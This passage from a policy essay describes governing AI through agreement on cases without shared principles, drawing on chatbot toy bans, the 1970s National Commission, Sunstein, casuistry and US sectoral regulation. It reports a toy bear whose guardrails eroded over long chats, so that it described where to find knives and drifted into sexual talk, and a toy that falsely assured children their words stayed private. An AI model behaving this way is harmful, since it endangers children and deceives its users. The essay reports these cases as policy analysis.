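# Governing AI by agreeing on cases while disagreeing on principles

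## What it means to agree on cases but not on principles

AI governance is the work of deciding, through laws, technical standards and company rules, how people may build and use artificial intelligence. People who do this work disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Some worry most about biased decisions, some about faulty products, and some about machines that escape human control. They can still agree that a particular use needs a ban, a test or a warning. A case-level agreement like this settles what to do about a particular use or product without requiring people to share the same reasons. Lawyers and medical ethicists have relied on such agreements for decades, but it is much less clear whether these agreements can support lasting rules for AI.

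Chatbot toys are a recent example. On November 24, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on making, distributing or selling toys that let children talk to an AI chatbot. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) reports penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's governor had approved a four-year ban in September. The state's Senate passed it unanimously and its Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. In Congress, the Republican Blake Moore has introduced a bill to ban the toys nationally.

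Much of the alarm goes back to tests in 2025 by the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organization. Its researchers tested a teddy bear called Kumma, which explained where to find knives, gave instructions for lighting a match and drifted into sexually explicit talk. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) recounts that the bear's guardrails, the limits on what a chatbot will talk about, held at first but broke down as the conversation went on.

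People object to these toys for different reasons. Padilla, the Democrat who wrote the California bill, treats them as a product safety issue. The state already protects children from toxic substances and choking hazards in toys, and Padilla wants similar standards for the software inside. Moore's reasons are partly moral. In *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Office of Congressman Blake Moore, 2026), Moore argues that children have a lot to learn about "relational maturity, self-control, and self-discipline" and should not come to think that playing with AI resembles a real relationship. The child-advocacy group Fairplay (2026) published a letter to toy companies that raises a developmental concern, that simulated friendship in early childhood could make it harder to form friendships later. In the Institute for Family Studies' *AI Toys Should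 Be On Your Holiday Naughty List*, Emily Harrison, a fellow of a Christian center, objects that the toys crowd out imaginative play, useful boredom and the bond between parent and child. Raja Krishnamoorthi, writing for the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), fears that Chinese authorities could demand the voice recordings that Chinese-made toys collect.

These critics don't all want a ban. Harrison was advising parents, and Krishnamoorthi asked the Department of Education for a public-awareness campaign. Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, shares the concern but opposes the California ban, arguing that people will know no more about AI toys in 2031 than they do now. Hinduja points out that publicity alone led Kumma's maker to pull the bear and run a safety audit. So more of the critics agree that something is wrong than agree on what to do about it. Still,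 74 of the 75 Assembly members who voted yes or no supported the ban, and they didn't have to agree on a reason to do so.

### Incompletely theorized agreements

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein supplied the standard vocabulary for this pattern. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes people in legal disputes who agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation of it, without taking up fundamental principles. To theorize a subject completely, a person would need a general theory and the steps that lead from it to a concrete conclusion. Hardly anyone has both, and groups have them even less often. In an incompletely theorized agreement, the parties leave the general theory, or its application, unsettled. Sunstein's 1994 Harvard lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, distinguished three kinds of these agreements.

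In one kind of agreement, people accept an abstract principle and leave its application open. For example, people who agree that murder is wrong disagree about abortion, and people who favor racial equality disagree about affirmative action. Legislators do something similar when they tell an agency to make its rules "feasible" or to provide "a margin of safety", leaving officials who had no part in the bargain to work out what the words require. "AI products should be safe for children" is a principle of this type, and a toymaker could endorse it as easily as Fairplay could.

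In another kind of agreement, people share a mid-level principle but disagree about both the theory behind it and how it applies to particular cases. Sunstein's example is the rule that government may not discriminate by race. Its supporters may have no general theory of equality, and may disagree about whether officials can ever segregate a prison when racial tensions are severe. For toys, the principle might be that companies should not manipulate children. One supporter may care about a child's independence and another about lost playtime, and they may disagree about whether offering a bonus for daily use counts as manipulation.

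Sunstein was most interested in agreement on a particular outcome and the low-level rules or reasons that account for it. People can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and accept that it applies to the defendant Jones, without much of a theory of criminal punishment. They can support protecting endangered species because they feel obligations to nature, because they value stable ecosystems, or because an obscure species might one day yield a medicine. "Low-level" is a relative term. A reason counts as low-level if it does not derive from a large theory of what is right or good and is compatible with one or more such theories. For example, "This bear explained to testers where to find the knives" is a very low-level reason.

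Case-level agreement is this last kind, and it matters most for AI rules. Sunstein had mainly judges in mind but also applied the idea to statutes, including endangered species laws, so it easily covers a ban on a class of toys. His idea is roughly the opposite of a better-known one from the philosopher John Rawls, who hoped that people of different faiths and philosophies could reach an "overlapping consensus" on abstract principles of justice. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online reference, gives the example of Catholics and secular humanists who affirm the same account of justice on different grounds. Sunstein starts with people who cannot agree on abstract principles and looks for agreement at a more concrete level.

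### Five theories of AI harm

A theory of AI harm is a general account of what makes AI harmful. Five of them recur in arguments about regulation:

- Unfair treatment and violated rights. AI systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or a visa, and they can disadvantage people by race, sex or disability or leave them no way to contest the result. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, the paper that proposed Sunstein's idea as a basis for AI policy, mention the public reaction against discriminatory algorithms in Britain's visa system.
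- Defective products. On this view an AI product is like a car or a crib: bad design can hurt people, and the maker should test it, fix it, recall it or pay for the damage.
- Deception of consumers. Companies may exaggerate what their AI can do, or the AI itself may mislead the user. In Santa Clara University's *Bunnies that switch voices, sunflowers that claim to be cacti*, one toy assures its testers that it won't "tell anyone else" what they say, though its maker's policy allows the company to share conversation data.
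- Misuse of dangerous capabilities. Here the danger comes from a person with bad aims and a capable model, who might use it to break into computer networks or to develop a biological weapon.
- Loss of human control. An AI system might act against the wishes of the people responsible for it, who then cannot correct or stop it. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is especially concerned about AI that improves itself without human oversight. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that developers must avoid it.

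Many people hold several of these views at once, but the choice between them still has practical consequences because each leads to a different remedy. People who worry mainly about unfair treatment will want audits for bias and a right of appeal. Those who worry about misuse will want limits on who can use the strongest models, and some who fear losing control call for a halt to certain kinds of development. The toy debate draws mostly on the views about defective products and deception. Loss of control is almost irrelevant to a teddy bear, and the objections above about children's friendships and Chinese jurisdiction don't fit any of the five views very well.

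### Rules for uses and rules for models

Sectoral regulation is one of the two main ways governments organize AI rules. The regulator for each field, such as medicine, banking or road safety, handles AI in that field, mostly under laws not written for AI. The United States mostly takes this approach. Three senators sought this kind of regulation when they asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to address the risks of AI toys, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*.

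Horizontal regulation means one law that sets rules for AI across all sectors. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the leading example. It bans some practices and puts strict requirements on high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk because of a use that the Act lists or because of its role in a regulated product.

Both approaches rely on intended purpose, the use that a maker states for a product. (The term in American medical device law is "intended use".) Software that a company sells for finding tumors in X-rays is a medical device, while similar software for sorting holiday photos is not. A California bill also defines toys by their intended purpose. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 867* (2026), the state senate's summary of the bill as it stood in May, a product is a toy if its maker designed it, or meant it, for children to play with. The Civil Justice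 Association of California objected that the definition could cover interactive products that nobody markets mainly as toys, and that manufacturers would struggle to tell whether it covered theirs.

The chatbot inside the toy raises a harder problem. It usually runs on a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The familiar kind is the large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, which learns from huge quantities of text. Toymakers pay for access to one and put it in a plush animal. Moore's office notes that nearly all the major chatbot companies bar unsupervised children under 13 from their own services but have let toymakers license the technology.

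A rule that regulates AI by its use is hard to apply to such a model. The company that trained the model knows most about its abilities and can change its behavior, but has declared no single use for a regulator to judge. The toymaker has declared a use, but bought the model from someone else, and PIRG's R.J. Cross told Giella that toymakers can't always put the right guardrails around it. No one can list every use of the model, so no one can test it for all of them in advance. A toy ban does not cover a child who talks to the same model on a parent's phone. Some dangers involve no declared use at all, such as when a criminal asks the model for help with a cyberattack.

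Lawmakers can respond by regulating the model itself, however people use it. They usually target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines these as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. That definition moves along with the technology, but applying it takes constant testing. Lawmakers have generally preferred compute thresholds, which are easier to measure because they are legal cutoffs based on the number of calculations used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites thresholds of 10^25 calculations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It also concedes that the basic weakness of any threshold is that it sorts models into two groups, while most risks rise gradually.

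### Three tests of durability

An agreement on cases is worth much more if it is durable, meaning that it survives new cases, changes of government and changes in the technology.

New cases can split people who agreed for different reasons. Giella reports that PIRG's 2026 tests found strong guardrails in a talking rocket from the company Curio, and found the Miko 3 robot "much less clingy", with an option to turn its chatbot off. Anyone who supported a ban because the toys were unsafe now has some reason to allow these two. Cross thinks there could be room for toys that really are educational tools. But better guardrails don't address the objection that a machine should not play the part of a child's friend. Sherrie Rollins Westin, who runs Sesame Workshop, has ruled out an AI-powered Elmo because it might compete with the connection between adult and child, and making Elmo better behaved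 would not reduce that competition. Sunstein recognized the general problem that people who reason from one case to the next have to explain which similarities matter, and that trying to do so can push them toward the theory they had hoped to avoid.

A change of government poses a different threat, because new leaders can repeal a law or stop enforcing it. A law with an expiry date also needs a fresh agreement to continue, even if nobody opposes it. California's toy ban expires on January 1, 2031, and New York's runs for five years from the end of February 2027, according to *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (Cluley, 2026). State laws in the US can also be displaced by federal law, which is called preemption. If a future Congress passed a mild toy-safety law that preempted state rules on the subject, the California and New York bans would no longer apply. Under "floor preemption", the federal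 law sets only a minimum, and stricter state laws survive.

An agreement can also become outdated because the technology changes, even if its supporters still hold the same views. This has happened quickly with compute thresholds. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule that used the 10^26 threshold from the 2023 executive order would therefore miss several of the models its drafters would most want to cover. Lawmakers who still agreed that the most powerful models need scrutiny would have to decide what to measure and set a new threshold. Those who fear misuse might choose a model's skill at hacking or biology, while those who fear loss of control might choose its ability to carry out AI research on its own.

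## 1974 to 2000: agreement without theory in medical ethics and law

Twenty years before Sunstein's lectures, a federal commission on medical research was reaching the kind of agreements he would later describe. Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research in 1974, largely in response to scandals. The most notorious was the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men in Alabama for decades without treating it. The Commission advised the government on what kinds of research it could acceptably fund.

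### How the National Commission worked

Yoshimitsu and Oshiro count two philosophers or theologians, three physicians, two biomedical researchers, three lawyers and one representative of the public among the Commission's eleven members. One member was Albert Jonsen, then a Catholic priest and one of the very few professors of medical ethics at American medical schools. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked on the staff. He had argued in an earlier book that people without common ground cannot reach rational agreement, so he had some reason to expect the Commission to fail.

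In a 2004 oral history interview with the US Department of Health and Human Services, Jonsen recalled that the deadline for the first report, on research with human fetuses, was so short that members "didn't have time to wonder what we were supposed to do". They then worked through topics Congress had assigned: research on children, on prisoners and on people in mental institutions, brain surgery to change behavior, and the committees that review studies before they begin. They produced 15 long reports. Commissioners drafted the text themselves, which is rare for a federal body, and most of their recommendations became regulations.

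Toulmin, in an HHS interview the same day, recalled that at the end of each topic perhaps two of the eleven commissioners would dissent. The others would agree on which research was acceptable, but for different reasons. The "Protestants agreed for Protestant reasons", he said, the Catholics for Catholic reasons and the Jews for Jewish reasons. He had given the same account in a 1981 article, which the Institute of Medicine quotes at length in *The Value of Consensus* (1995). The commissioners knew what they were agreeing to, he wrote, but "could not agree why they agreed about it".

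Toulmin had a thesis to defend, as the title of his 1981 article, *The Tyranny of Principles*, shows. In 2004 he also misremembered Tuskegee as a study in which doctors injected patients with cancerous substances, confusing it with a separate scandal at a Brooklyn hospital. But the article appeared only three years after the Commission finished, and Jonsen, who had a vote on the Commission, later made the same claim in a book he wrote with Toulmin.

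A few clear cases guided the commissioners. Nobody would defend Tuskegee, and Toulmin said it gave them a "backstop" against which to compare harder questions. Some research was clearly acceptable. After a young lawyer from New York denounced all research on young children at a public hearing, the commissioners said they would have to find a way of "decriminalizing Piaget", the Swiss psychologist who studied how children think by watching them and giving them puzzles. They didn't need a theory of consent to see that a rule forbidding such research went too far.

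Sometimes they could not settle a question even this way. Jonsen said that the report on children almost stalled over studies that offer the child no direct benefit and carry more than minimal risk, but answer some very urgent need. The model was research to prevent polio. Approving such studies seemed to go against all the Commission's principles, yet nobody wanted to forbid the next polio vaccine. The members left the question open until an actual case arose and people could see its urgency and risks.

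Congress had also told the Commission to identify the basic ethical principles of research, and the Belmont Report of 1978 named three. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher who contributed to the work, matches each one to a practice: respect for persons to informed consent, beneficence to the weighing of risks and benefits, and justice to the choice of research subjects. Jonsen thought the report was too abstract to attract much attention and less important than the recommendations on particular kinds of research, but it became the Commission's best-known product. Beauchamp and James Childress built their textbook of medical ethics around its principles, after splitting beneficence into two, and researchers in many countries adopted the report as a model.

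Toulmin's story needs a qualification, because the commissioners agreed on three short, moderately general principles as well as on particular kinds of research. They disagreed about the reasons behind the principles, such as why a person deserves respect, and they never ranked the three. Toulmin thought the members had been "too easily satisfied" with the wording and had not examined how to balance one principle against another. Jonsen was content to leave the balancing to particular cases. He compared the principles to the Bill of Rights, which isn't ranked either, so courts settle conflicts between rights as they come up.

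These agreements have lasted for decades, though new cases have strained them. The Commission set out to protect people from research, but when AIDS appeared, patients wanted to get into drug trials because no treatment existed outside them. Jonsen recalled general agreement that this was acceptable. He was much less comfortable when drug companies later advertised trials for less urgent conditions as a chance to be first with something new. The Belmont Report did not mention researchers' financial conflicts of interest, because in the 1970s researchers rarely thought of profiting from their discoveries.

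### Casuistry: reasoning from clear cases

Jonsen and Toulmin drew on their experience to set out a general method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (Jonsen and Toulmin, 1988). Casuistry means settling moral questions case by case. Catholic theologians practiced it widely in the 16th and 17th centuries, until critics such as Blaise Pascal ridiculed it as a way of excusing almost anything, and the word still sounds like an insult. Jonsen and Toulmin argued that the fault lay in how the method had been abused.

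Their method starts with paradigm cases, examples of cruelty or kindness, lying or honesty, that even a small child "knows at a glance". To judge a hard case, a person looks for the paradigms it most resembles and asks how it differs from them. Principles summarize what people have concluded about many cases, and each new case refines them.

The bioethicist John Arras gives an example in *Principles and Particularity* (1994). The director of a respectable nursing home wants to study why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat, but the patients cannot give informed consent. The paradigm of wrongful research is the Nazi doctors' experiments, in which they froze prisoners, and people usually conclude from them that research always requires consent. A casuist would examine how the two cases differ before applying that lesson. The Nazi doctors performed lethal experiments on enslaved prisoners,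 while the director would film patients at meals in a regulated home, with their families' consent and an ethics committee watching. These differences might be great enough for the study to go ahead without the patients' own consent. On this view, the importance of consent depends on details like these.

Casuists also argue that people are surer that the Nazi experiments were wrong than they are of any theory about why. If a moral theory approved of the experiments, most people would reject the theory. This helps explain how commissioners with different religions could trust their shared verdicts more than the arguments each would have given for them.

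Arras distinguishes a strict version of casuistry from a moderate one. Strict casuists hold that principles only summarize judgments about cases and have no authority of their own, and Arras lists Toulmin's 1981 article as an example. Arras thinks this goes too far. The rule that doctors should keep patients' secrets may have grown out of experience with particular patients, but it still gives a doctor a reason to keep the next patient's secrets. Moderate casuists let principles guide judgments about cases and let those judgments correct the principles, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

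### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein reached a similar position by studying courts. He describes reasoning by analogy as a form of casuistry, and he argues from the conditions in which judges work. There are many judges, and they disagree about liberty, equality and property about as much as other citizens do. They have many cases to decide and little time for each. After each decision they must keep working together, and the losing side must keep living under the law. If judges had to settle their deepest disagreements first, they would seldom finish. Sunstein therefore recommends that they stay at the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case.

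Rules and analogies both let people agree without sharing a theory. For example, people can agree on what a speed limit or an endangered species law means and whom it binds while having different reasons for it.

When no rule settles the matter, judges compare cases. Sunstein breaks the comparison into five steps:

1. A decided case, A, has certain features.
2. A new case, B, shares some of them and differs in others.
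3. The law treats A in a certain way.
4. Some low-level principle, which the judge works out by thinking about the two cases together, explains why.
5. The same principle covers B, so the law should treat B the same way.

For example, an employer may not fire a worker for agreeing to serve on a jury. The reason might be that employers cannot require workers to break the law. If so, an employer also may not fire a worker for refusing to lie under oath. People can follow this reasoning without a theory of labor markets.

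Sunstein's most detailed example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to set the penalties that would best deter crime, but there was no evidence linking small differences in sentences to the amount of crime. The members gave up on both theories and started from the average sentences that judges had imposed in the past, giving specific reasons where they departed from those averages. Stephen Breyer, a member who later became a Supreme Court justice, explained that they could not do it any other way because "there are such good arguments all over the place".

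Sunstein thinks agreement without theory has merits beyond convenience. It lets judges show respect for people who disagree with them. A judge can uphold abortion rights on the basis of precedent, without telling opponents that they are wrong about whether a fetus is a human being. The losers also "lose a decision, but not the world", because the court has not ruled against their whole outlook and they may win next time. And judges who avoid theories of equality can change their minds more easily when they learn something new. Judges once compared homosexual relations to incest, a comparison that was already sharply disputed when Sunstein gave the lectures in 1994. A court that had written the comparison into a complete theory of equality would have had more to undo. Sunstein adds that a single theory of free speech or property is usually too simple, since people value these things in several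 ways at once.

Sunstein admits that people can agree on something bad. A rule against employing anyone under 20 might be clear and still be unjust. His argument also applies mainly to judges, who lack an electoral mandate and the means to carry out large reforms. He accepts high-level theories in democratic politics and credits them with a part in the Civil War, the New Deal and the women's movement. Later writers on AI policy applied his idea to legislatures and agencies, where his reasons for avoiding theory are weaker.

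### Rawls's overlapping consensus

John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus addressed the same problem of deep disagreement. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how a society could stay just and stable when its citizens hold incompatible religions and philosophies. He proposed that they could all support the same abstract principles of justice, such as equal basic liberties, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. They may still disagree about a particular case, and argue about it using the principles they share.

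Sunstein notes that both ideas are meant to produce stability among people with different views of life. But he doubts that Rawls's version describes real democracies, whose citizens disagree about justice as well as religion and often distrust abstractions altogether.

Rawls and Sunstein also expect agreements to last for different reasons. Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a mere truce, which each side will break once it is strong enough to win. He argues that people who support a principle for their own moral reasons will keep supporting it when their side gains power. Sunstein expects only that most losers will put up with a decision that doesn't challenge their deepest convictions and leaves them a chance of winning the next one. They may lose patience after a long run of defeats, or when a case directly challenges those convictions.

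The National Commission reached both kinds of agreement. Its rules for research on prisoners and children fit Sunstein's description, and the Belmont principles are closer to Rawls's. The Institute of Medicine draws on Toulmin's story to argue that consensus in a divided society will often be overlapping.

### Whether comparing cases already takes a principle

Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so anyone comparing them must decide which similarities matter. Arras raises this objection to strict casuists. He says they write as if people could move from case to case by "immaculate perception", when matching a case to one precedent rather than another requires some norm of moral relevance, stated or not.

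The worker who would not lie under oath shows how this can cause trouble. Suppose an employer fires someone for reporting the company's fraud to the police. If the principle behind the earlier cases is that employers cannot make workers break the law, this worker has no protection, because the employer did not ask for a crime. If it is that employers cannot punish people for helping the justice system, the worker is protected. Both principles explain the jury and perjury cases equally well. To choose between them, a judge has to say something about how far an employer's power should reach, which is a step toward a theory.

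Sunstein accepts most of this. He agrees that reasoning by analogy always involves principles, and includes them in his fourth step. He claims only that low-level principles are usually enough. Moderate casuists say something similar when they describe principles and cases as shaping each other. These replies answer the charge that the method is incoherent, but they don't show that low-level principles will be enough in any given case. The cases where such principles aren't enough are likely to be new ones.

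The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that no judge could promise to rely only on low-level principles. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argued that judges should decide cases by the principles that best fit and justify the law as a whole. He imagined a judge named Hercules, with unlimited time and talent, who would work out the complete theory before deciding cases from it. Dworkin knew that real judges begin with the case in front of them. But in his view, the claim that a worker has a legal right means that the best justification of the law supports the worker. Anyone can challenge that claim by pointing to another part of the law that seems to rest on a different principle. The judge then has to look for a more general principle that explains both, and may have to go further if the challenge continues. Dworkin called this "justificatory ascent" in a 1997 lecture, *In Praise of Theory*.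 He thought that most cases never require it, but that a judge cannot know in advance which ones will.

Sunstein's answer in the lectures is mainly about institutions. The law is the work of thousands of legislators and judges who made compromises at different times, and he thinks it very unlikely that one set of principles explains it all. Judges who insist on coherence will have to discard many settled decisions, and they may discard the wrong ones. Sunstein still allows judges to use larger theories when a case requires it, or when the argument for a theory is strong enough that many judges accept it. So he and Dworkin agree that judges will sometimes need theory, but disagree about whether it should be the aim or the last resort. Dworkin is more persuasive about cases that fall between two lines of precedent, where the low-level reasons conflict, but Sunstein is more persuasive about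 the many other cases.

### Whether case reasoning repeats prevailing bias

Arras also worried that casuists start from whatever their society already believes. If paradigm cases get their authority from shared conviction, a shared prejudice can pass for a paradigm. *Getting Down to Cases*, his essay on Jonsen and Toulmin, examines how hard it is to identify morally significant cases and how casuists handle consensus. For decades few doctors treated the Tuskegee syphilis study as a clear case of wrongdoing, although the researchers did not hide it from the profession.

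The people who describe a case can also slant it. Arras points out that in the early years of medical ethics, doctors, nurses and social workers supplied the case studies, which were usually a few paragraphs long. They covered the diagnosis and the caregiver's dilemma but included little about the patient's history or view of the illness. Difficult questions in obstetrics were labeled "maternal/fetal conflicts". Arras accepts that such conflicts can occur, but thinks the label hides others, such as those between the mother and her doctors, and can make unjust background conditions look normal.

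Sunstein concedes that when the Sentencing Commission built its guidelines on past practice, it may have built in ignorance, confusion or prejudice as well. But he replies that reasoning from cases also lets people correct themselves. Lawyers gradually came to accept that sex discrimination resembles race discrimination, which they could do because nobody had permanently fixed the meaning of equality. He also allows judges, as an exception, to openly attack commitments that deny some people's basic dignity.

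The first reply is weaker than it looks, because Sunstein himself gives large theories a role in the women's movement. Lawyers may have accepted the new comparison one case at a time, but people arguing from general ideas about equality had already made it plausible. A commission or court that relies on settled convictions seems to need outsiders who challenge them. The essay *Bioethics: A "New" Prudence for an Emergent Paradigm?* raises a related doubt about whether there are enough settled convictions to start from on questions driven by new technology.

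Defenders of case-based reasoning can fairly say that abstract principles don't remove bias either. Arras himself describes how the principle of autonomy came to mean different things in American and German abortion law. His remedy is to check principles and verdicts against each other.

### The discursive dilemma

A group that agrees only on verdicts can contradict itself even when every member reasons well. Legal scholars noticed this in courts with several judges, and philosophers later called it the discursive dilemma. It can arise with only three voters and two premises.

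Suppose that a committee must decide whether to forbid a study. All three members accept the same rule, that they should forbid the study if it is too risky or if the consent procedure is inadequate, and otherwise allow it. They judge the facts as follows:

| | Too risky? | Consent inadequate? | Forbid the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Member C | No | No | No |
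| Majority | No (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) |

Each member's views are consistent. A votes to forbid the study because of the risk, B votes to forbid it because of the consent procedure, and C finds both acceptable. The committee therefore forbids the study by two votes to one. Yet a majority (B and C) finds the risk acceptable, and a majority (A and C) finds the consent procedure acceptable. All three members accept that the study should be forbidden if and only if it is too risky or its consent procedure is inadequate. The majority views on risk and consent therefore imply that the study should not be forbidden, which contradicts the committee's decision.

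Now suppose a second study has exactly the same risk and a consent procedure that everyone considers excellent. A researcher looks up the first decision to find out whether the committee will allow the new study. It should fail if the committee stopped the first study because of risk, and pass if the reason was consent. The verdict fits both explanations, but a majority rejected each of them, so Sunstein's fourth step, finding the principle that explains the decided case, gives no answer here. With the same members voting, B and C would allow the second study. If C retired and someone who shared A's view of the risk took the seat, the committee would forbid it.

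The committee could avoid the contradiction by voting on the reasons and letting the verdict follow from them. It would then find both the risk and the consent acceptable and would have to allow the first study, although two of its three members think it should be forbidden. The members would also have to argue about their reasons in public, which an incompletely theorized agreement is supposed to make unnecessary. The political philosopher Christian List (2006), in *The discursive dilemma and public reason*, treats this as a choice between two ideals of democracy. Under one, people decide together only what to do and keep their reasons private, while under the other they also decide on the reasons together.

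The dilemma does not arise if, for instance, A and B both object to the risk. The kind of incompletely theorized agreement that interests Sunstein includes a shared low-level reason as well as a shared result, and when the members do share that reason, the next committee can use it. Sunstein mentions the wider problem in a footnote, where he notes that members of a group with different rationales can vote strategically and bargain, but he leaves it for another occasion.

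The National Commission also had some protection, because it published long chapters explaining how it had reached its recommendations. A hospital committee reviewing a new kind of study could read the explanation as well as the rule. Judges write opinions for much the same purpose. Legislators usually vote only on the text of a law, so two members who vote for the same ban may never find out that they would disagree about the next one.

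## 2011 to 2022: US agencies apply existing law to AI, one sector at a time

Congress passed no general AI law in these years, so the agencies for each sector applied existing statutes, most of which Congress wrote in the 1960s and 1970s to address a particular kind of injury. Officials could apply these statutes to an algorithm without a view about what makes AI dangerous, or even a definition of AI. The agencies made many case-level rules this way. Since January 2025, an administration that rejects some of the thinking behind those rules has been deciding which ones to keep. Its decisions are a test of whether such rules can outlast a change of government.

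### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. For most others, the maker can seek clearance under section 510(k) by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the predicate). If a device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, the maker can use the De Novo process to ask the FDA to create a new category for it.

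The 510(k) route resembles the reasoning by analogy that Sunstein described in judges. The maker picks an earlier device, shows that both have the same intended use, and explains why any difference in technology raises no new kind of safety question. FDA staff can compare the two devices without a theory of medical AI.

One such chain of comparisons began with IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. In 2018 it became the first device that the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. It had no predicate, so its maker took the De Novo route and submitted a study of 900 patients. The software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. The FDA authorized it only to detect that level of disease, in adults with diabetes, with a particular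 camera. When Eyenuk sought clearance for a similar system in 2020, it could name IDx-DR as its predicate.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after the September 4, 2026 update, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* separately counts 6 devices for 2015, 163 for 2022 and 335 for 2025.

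Of the 903 AI medical devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024, 877 came through 510(k), which compares a new device with an older one, and 22 through De Novo, according to RAPS (2025), a society of regulatory specialists. The comparison can take the place of evidence from patients. In almost a quarter of the submissions, the maker stated that it had done no clinical performance study.

Software also changes more often than an artificial hip does. A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the FDA, which is awkward for a maker that wants to retrain its model every few months. In December 2022 Congress let makers include a "predetermined change control plan" with their submission. The plan describes the changes the maker expects, how it will test each one and the risks of each. Once the FDA agrees to the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.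 According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI software in August 2025, seven months after the change of administration.

### Road safety

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before sale. Makers certify that their cars meet federal standards, and the agency can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The agency needed crash reports to find defects in automated driving, so in June 2021 it used its investigative powers to order companies to submit them. The order went to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. It covers systems that do all the driving in at least some conditions, as well as "Level 2" assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watch.

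The best-known penalty under the order involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its crash reports. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million and accept closer supervision. NHTSA could penalize Cruise for the omission without first deciding how safe a robotaxi has to be.

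The current administration kept the order but narrowed it, effective June 16, 2025, as part of a plan to speed up the use of automated vehicles (Sedgwick, 2025). Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because the car needed towing. A death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag opening, or a collision with a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user still triggers a report, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. In 2026, NHTSA applied to keep collecting the reports (*Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*).

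### Models inside banks

On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on "model risk". It applied to any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a credit score or a forecast of losses. The agencies told banks to keep an inventory of their models, validate each one, monitor its performance, and have qualified people who had not built it look for its faults. The guidance had no penalties of its own and relied on the supervisors' power to act against unsafe or unsound banking.

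JPMorgan Chase soon had the kind of failure the supervisors were worried about. In January 2012 it adopted a new model to measure the risk of a large portfolio of credit trades run from London, and the measured risk fell by about half. The bank's inquiry found that staff ran the model by copying and pasting between spreadsheets, and that one formula mistakenly divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. The trades lost about $6 billion. In a 2013 order, the Comptroller cited inadequate model risk management among the bank's failings and required it to improve. The model was not AI, but the same guidance applied when banks began to use machine learning.

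Bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* finds that the new text keeps the core structure of the old one. In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, however, the supervisors describe the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and promise not to criticize a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

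They also left out generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) mentions a plan to ask the public for information about both.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate, and amendments in 1976 required them to tell rejected applicants why. The reasons must be specific and must be the ones the lender actually used. A lender cannot simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

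In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court read this legal requirement strictly. The finance company had told a car loan applicant that his "credit references are insufficient", which the court found too vague.

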